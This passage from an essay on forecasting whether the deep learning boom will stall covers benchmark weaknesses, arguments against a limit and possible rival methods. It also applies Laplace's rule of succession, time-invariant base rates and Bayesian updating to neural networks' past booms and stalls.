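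Results are similar for ordinary office work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's staff, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared forecasts extrapolated from METR's tests with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80 percent success rate, the forecast task lengths were 33 times what OpenAI observed and 41 times what Google observed.

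*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, 2026) contains 136 sets of four closely related easy questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The best five of 18 models got between 96 and 98 percent of the questions right on a single try. To pass a set, a model had to answer each of the four questions correctly four times, and the same five models passed only 86 percent of the sets on average.

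If mistakes occurred at random, a model that is right 97 percent of the time would get 16 answers in a row right only 61 percent of the time. The actual rate was higher, so the mistakes cluster on particular questions, which suggests specific weaknesses more than general unreliability. Mistakes about pictures made up 73 percent of wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test with 2,876 questions about pictures, also finds consistent weaknesses on things that people see easily.

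Kelly and colleagues deliberately made the exam unfair to models by keeping only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. Individual volunteers answered 91 percent of the original questions correctly, which is lower than the best models' score on a single try. The results are useful for identifying models' remaining weaknesses, but they don't show how often models fail on ordinary easy questions.

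### The case against a limit

The strongest argument against a limit is how quickly models have overcome earlier ones. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI published solutions to ten problems in mathematics and computer science on whose main questions no one had made progress for at least a decade. Each solution cost less than $2,000 in computation, although OpenAI gave no figure for the problems it failed to solve. Solutions to the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis followed within a few months.

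Several of the people who found the weaknesses expect rapid improvement. Owen and Bye call recent progress "exceptionally fast" and think a model from a year earlier would have scored far worse on their task. Kapoor and colleagues expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and think AI's effects will be limited more by how fast people and organisations change. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, from METR's November update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report fast gains in the skills that AI research needs and say that these skills are becoming harder to measure.

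AI may also be speeding up its own development. METR examined Anthropic's internal data in October 2026 and concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with research and saw no strong diminishing returns (summarised in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). Outsiders can't check this properly because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

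A model can help researchers a great deal without inventing anything important, so a doubling of speed could be consistent with Owen and Bye's results. The model can write the code for an experiment, run it overnight and find the fault when it fails, while people choose what to try. If people still have to choose the experiments, that step will become the bottleneck as everything else gets faster, and the acceleration will level off. According to Lorica, however, Pachocki thinks AI could contribute to a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027.

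Models are uneven, but there is little sign so far that they have stopped improving. A lasting limit on their open-ended work would resemble the stall of the 1960s, when the available method could not do what people had promised. Minsky and Papert proved what a single trainable layer could not do, but nobody has a comparable theorem about research or judgment for present models. The case for a limit is therefore a forecast, like Minsky and Papert's mistaken 1988 guess about large networks. Even if the forecast is right, people would still use the models for programming, mathematics, translation and any other work that a person can check faster than do.

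### What could displace deep learning

A method that overcame these weaknesses would not necessarily replace neural networks. LeCun's alternative learns to predict how a scene will change instead of which word comes next, but it still uses networks with many layers trained by backpropagation. The learning agents that Sutton favours usually contain such networks too. If either approach succeeded, language models might lose their leading position and the companies that depend on them might lose a lot of money, but deep learning would continue, as it did when transformers replaced LSTM networks.

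Marcus's proposal comes closer to a change of method, because it would give symbols a central role. Parts of it already exist. For example, a language model, which is a neural network, can write a proof while Lean, a symbolic proof checker, checks every step. So far, combining networks with symbolic programs in this way has made the networks more useful.

To repeat what support vector machines did in the 1990s, a rival today would have to match neural networks in language, images or speech at a lower cost or with greater reliability. No other method does so now, but this is only modest reassurance, because support vector machines went from a new idea to the more fashionable method within about ten years. If a rival did appear, networks would probably stay in use for a long time, as the banks' cheque readers did.

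## What two stalls tell a forecaster

A forecaster can judge the risk of a third stall by studying what could cause one, or by counting how often similar booms stalled. Forecasters call the set of similar past cases a reference class, and the share with a given outcome the base rate. A builder who plans to finish a kitchen in six weeks can often get a better estimate from how long the last ten kitchens took.

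The obvious reference class here is earlier booms in neural networks. There are two, and both stalled.

### Two out of two

Taken literally, two stalls in two booms make a third certain, which is absurd on so little evidence. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace had an answer to this problem, the rule of succession. If something has happened in S out of T trials, the rule puts the chance that it happens in the next one at

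(S + 1)/(T + 2)

For two stalls in two booms, that is 3/4.

The rule assumes that, before any evidence, every underlying stall frequency p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The chance of two stalls in a row is p², so seeing two stalls makes higher values of p more likely. Averaging p with these weights gives ∫p³dp / ∫p²dp = (1/4)/(1/3) = 3/4. Adding two imaginary booms to the record, one that stalled and one that didn't, gives the same result.

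This result doesn't specify a date, so a stall in 2027 and a stall in 2080 would both count. It also assumes complete ignorance, although people know a good deal about why neural networks stalled. As Arbital's *Laplace's Rule of Succession* explains, Laplace used the rule to put the odds that the sun would rise tomorrow at about 1.8 million to one, but anyone who knows why the sun rises has no reason to treat all frequencies as equally likely.

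### Counting by years

To estimate when the present boom might stall, a forecaster needs a yearly stall rate. The first boom lasted about eight years, from 1958 to 1966, and the second about ten, from 1986 to 1996. The present one has lasted 14 years so far. That makes two stalls in 32 years of boom, or about 6 percent a year. (The years between booms don't count, because a method that has already stalled can't stall again.) At this rate, the chance of ten years without a stall is 0.9375¹⁰, or about 52 percent, so the chance of a stall by the end of 2036 is about 48 percent. The chance of a stall reaches 75 percent around 2048.

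Laplace's rule doesn't work well with years, because the answer depends on how long a trial is. The present boom has gone 14 years without a stall. Based on that record alone, the rule gives a 1/3 chance of a stall in the next 14 years if the past 14 count as one trial, and a 14/29 chance, or 48 percent, if each year counts as a trial.

Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, proposed a formula that avoids this. If S events happened in T years, the chance of none in the next t years is

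(1 + t/T)^−(S + 1)

For two stalls in 32 years, the formula gives a 56 percent chance of a stall within ten years. The "+ 1" adds an imaginary stall, which the formula needs when none has happened yet. Without it the chance is 42 percent, and the simple estimate of 48 percent lies between the two.

All these figures assume that a boom is as likely to stall in its fifteenth year as in its third. The two completed booms alone give a stall rate of 11 percent a year, and at that rate a boom has only about a 19 percent chance of lasting 14 years. The present boom's survival is some evidence, though not very strong, that it is less likely to stall than the others were.

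### Changing the dates and the definition

The start and end of a boom are matters of judgement, and so is the choice of what to count.

| What counts as a boom | Years of boom | Stalls | Chance per year | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1958–66, 1986–96, 2012–26 | 32 | 2 | 6.3% | 48% |
| Earlier endings: 1958–64, 1986–91, 2012–26 | 25 | 2 | 8.0% | 57% |
| Later endings and an earlier third start: 1958–69, 1986–2000, 2010–26 | 41 | 2 | 4.9% | 39% |
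| The two completed booms only | 18 | 2 | 11.1% | 69% |
| No stall in the 1990s: 1958–66, 1986–2026 | 48 | 1 | 2.1% | 19% |
| AI as a whole: 1956–73, 1980–88, 2012–26 | 39 | 2 | 5.1% | 41% |

Moving the dates by a few years changes the answer by about ten percentage points either way. Whether the 1990s count as a stall matters much more. Networks lost standing among researchers in those years, but their commercial use grew, so someone who cares mainly about commercial use could reasonably count only one stall.

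The last row follows the history in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016), a study for the funder Open Philanthropy. Muehlhauser put the peak of excitement about human-level AI between 1956 and 1973. The next wave, in the early 1980s, was mostly about expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's rules to a narrow task. The industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. Muehlhauser does not treat 1986 as the start of a separate boom, so the study's list of stalls and the list for neural networks have only the first stall in common.

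Historians don't agree on the dates either. Some that Muehlhauser read place the first "AI winter" around 1973, but Nils Nilsson, who had worked on the MINOS machines, called 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes".

The economist Robin Hanson counts the booms differently. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in 2019, he listed earlier booms of interest in AI in the 1930s, the 1960s and 70s, and the 1990s. If all three stalled, Laplace's rule would give a 4/5 chance that the next one stalls too. But one of Hanson's booms falls in the decade when neural networks stalled, so people use the word "boom" loosely.

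### Problems with the count

With only two events, a standard 90 percent confidence interval for the rate runs from about 1 to 18 percent a year, even if the dates in the first row are exactly right. Over ten years, that means the chance of at least one event is between 11 and 87 percent.

The two cases are also not independent. Minsky and Papert argued against neural networks both times, and nobody in either period could have trained a network the size of AlexNet. If the two stalls had largely the same cause, they are closer to one piece of evidence than two. With one stall in one boom, Laplace's rule would give a 2/3 probability that the next boom stalls.

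Conditions have also changed, since networks now outperform their rivals and earn a lot of money. This is a good reason to put the chance of another stall below the base rate. But a forecaster in 1988 could have argued similarly that backpropagation had removed the main technical obstacle of the 1960s, and networks stalled anyway. Commercial success doesn't rule out a stall either. According to a textbook that Muehlhauser quotes, one expert system was saving the Digital Equipment Corporation an estimated $40 million a year by 1986, and the chemical company DuPont had 100 such systems in use. The market for expert systems collapsed soon afterwards.

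The most serious problem is selection. People study the history of neural networks because the method eventually succeeded after two setbacks, so the record is guaranteed to contain both stalls and a recovery. This leaves out methods that grew steadily and methods that stalled and never came back. Expert systems, for example, never regained the standing they had in the 1980s. If 20 methods boomed and stalled, and only two recovered, the true recovery rate would be 10 percent, but a historian who studied only today's successful methods would find a rate of 100 percent.

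Sevilla and Erdil discuss a simpler version of this problem. If someone starts the clock at the first recorded earthquake, that earthquake is no evidence of how often earthquakes happen, because the record was bound to include it. Applying this reasoning strictly to neural networks means excluding both stalls and using only the 14 years since 2012. Their formula then gives a 42 percent chance of a stall within ten years, but that figure comes entirely from the imaginary event. They warn that the formula overestimates the chance in such cases if there are other reasons to expect a long wait.

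A proper base rate would need a list of methods chosen because they boomed, regardless of what happened next. The economics site EconoFact covers a wider class, investment booms in new technologies, and finds that booms such as those in railways and the internet often ended in disappointment, although the long-term returns were eventually large. These examples have the same bias, because railways and the internet are famous for having succeeded.

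### Confident dismissals

The two stalls lasted about 20 and 16 years, and neither showed that neural networks could not work. People who concluded that the method had failed for good were as wrong as those who made the promises of 1958. Such dismissals included Minsky and Papert's 1969 guess that adding layers would not help and the leading AI textbook's 1995 advice against networks. The promises were roughly right about what networks would do but decades too early, while the dismissals held up for 15 or 20 years before proving wrong.

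Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, did better than either side by separating the two questions. In a 1963 article that Muehlhauser quotes, Shannon wrote that simulating networks of nerve cells had "a long-range future", but that he did not expect spectacular results within "the next decade or two" without a breakthrough in neurophysiology. He noted that simulated networks had a few thousand nerve cells at most, while the brain was then estimated to have about ten billion. His forecast was excellent, except that backpropagation, which became widely known 23 years later, did not come from neurophysiology.

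Muehlhauser also considered what a careful outsider would have concluded in the 1960s. He thought he might well have believed the excitement after less than 15 hours of study, mostly spent talking to optimists, but would probably have come closer to Shannon's view after more than 40 hours. He admits that hindsight makes this hard to judge. Opinion was divided even near the peak. In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists in or near the field, 27 percent expected human-level AI within 20 years, and 42 percent thought it would take more than 50.

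Forecasters can also use base rates to dismiss a boom too readily. Hanson told AI Impacts that people in every boom pointed to impressive demonstrations, and that the current boom looked no different from the outside. He expected human-level AI to take at least a century, perhaps several. It is too early to test that forecast, but his comparison with earlier booms has become much less plausible because more than a billion people now use AI, far more than in any earlier boom.

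Between 2021 and 2023 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt ran a forecasting experiment on AI test scores. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that superforecasters, people with excellent records on general questions, underestimated progress by more than the other groups. By the second year machine-learning researchers were better calibrated, but the superforecasters' predictions were still too low. This may be partly because superforecasters typically rely a good deal on base rates.

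### How published forecasts use the past

The most detailed reference-class forecast is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), not stalls. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) defined AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person, at no greater cost. He asked what someone should expect if they knew only how much effort had gone into AI since 1956 and that this effort had not yet produced AGI.

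By the end of 2020, AI research had gone 64 years without producing AGI, so Laplace's rule gives a 1/66 chance of success in the next year. The chance of 16 more failures is 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81, which leaves a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2036. But the same rule would have given a 50 percent chance of success in the first year and 91 percent within ten years, which is too optimistic a starting assumption for a very ambitious project.

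Davidson therefore replaced the initial 50 percent with a much lower figure, informed by several reference classes. One was a list of 11 major achievements in science and technology, which took a median of 75 years. A list of successes has a selection bias, which he allowed for in his more conservative estimates. His central estimate for the first year was 1/300. With an initial chance of 1/N, the chance after n failures becomes 1/(N + n), so after 64 failures it was 1/364 for the next year, which gives a cumulative chance of about 4 percent by 2036.

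Past booms and stalls do not appear in this calculation, since a year of enthusiasm and a year of neglect both count as one failure. The deep learning era enters in two other ways. One is the start date. Davidson also tried starting in 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to the brain's became affordable, which matters surprisingly little:

| Chance of AGI in the first year | Start in 1956 | Start in 2000 | Start in 2012 |
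|---|---|---|---|
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 4.8% | 5.0% |
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 12% | 13% |

The first two columns of results are his, and the last applies his formula to the year of AlexNet. A few decades of failure are unsurprising when the initial chance is low, so including or excluding them makes little difference.

Counting trials by computing power instead of years has a larger effect on Davidson's estimate. If each 1 percent increase in the largest training run is a trial, the rapid growth of deep learning produces many trials in a few years, and his central estimate rises to 15 percent. After weighing all the versions, he arrived at 8 percent by 2036, with a plausible range of 1 to 18 percent.

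He deliberately excluded evidence of how close AI already was to the goal. That was reasonable for a starting point in 2021, but such evidence should now count for much more than the starting point. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists the 8 percent as one of several forecasts that together cover a broad range of dates. In a report for the research organisation RAND that language models largely drafted and people checked, Sarma and colleagues recommend the method as a check on more detailed models, which may share the same errors.

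No forecasting method has a track record that would show which one to trust. Sarma and colleagues point out that nobody can check AGI forecasts against the outcome yet. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for lessons in past forecasts on other subjects that looked ten or more years ahead, but found many too vague to score.

### Combining the base rate with new evidence

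Bayes' rule offers a way to start from the base rate and then adjust it for what is different now. It is easiest to use with odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if a stall is coming)/(chance of the evidence if not)

A 48 percent chance of a stall within ten years means odds of 48/52, or 0.92. One piece of evidence is that no rival method comes close to neural networks in language, images or speech. Suppose this would be true in 40 percent of cases where a stall follows within ten years and 80 percent where none does. Dividing 40 by 80 gives a ratio of 0.5, which halves the odds to 0.46 and lowers the chance of a stall to 32 percent.

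Other evidence makes a stall more likely. Chip stocks lost about a quarter of their value in October and November 2026. If a fall like that has a 30 percent chance of happening when a stall is coming and a 20 percent chance otherwise, the likelihood ratio is 1.5. That raises the odds of a stall to 0.69, or a 41 percent chance.

These ratios are guesses, but writing them down makes it easier to see what two people disagree about and to avoid double counting. The networks' lead over rivals, number of users and revenue are closely connected, so someone who halved the odds separately for each would reach 10 percent too easily. The 14 years of growth are already in the base rate, so they shouldn't count again as evidence.

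The starting point matters about as much as the evidence:

| Base rate over ten years | Ratio of 1 (no change) | Ratio of 1/2 | Ratio of 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19% (no stall in the 1990s) | 19% | 10% | 6% |
| 48% (first estimate) | 48% | 32% | 19% |
| 69% (completed booms only) | 69% | 53% | 36% |

The second boom is a useful test of how far to adjust a forecast when conditions change. By 1988 one earlier boom had stalled, so Laplace's rule gave a 2/3 chance that the new one would stall too, or odds of 2 to 1. Backpropagation was a real change, and multiplying the odds by 1/2 to account for it would have lowered the chance to 50 percent, which looks sensible in hindsight. A forecaster impressed enough to multiply by 1/10 would have put the chance at 17 percent and been badly surprised when the boom stalled.

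Today's evidence is stronger than that of 1988, because networks now win on many tests, not just a few demonstrations. A ratio between 1/2 and 1/4 seems fair for all of today's evidence together, including the fall in share prices. With the first estimate of the base rate, that gives a 19 to 32 percent chance that deep learning stalls by the end of 2036.

Much of that risk is probably financial. For example, a 20 percent chance that investment collapses and a 5 percent chance that a rival method takes over would, if independent, give a 24 percent chance of a stall. The rival method, though less likely, would do more lasting damage to neural networks.
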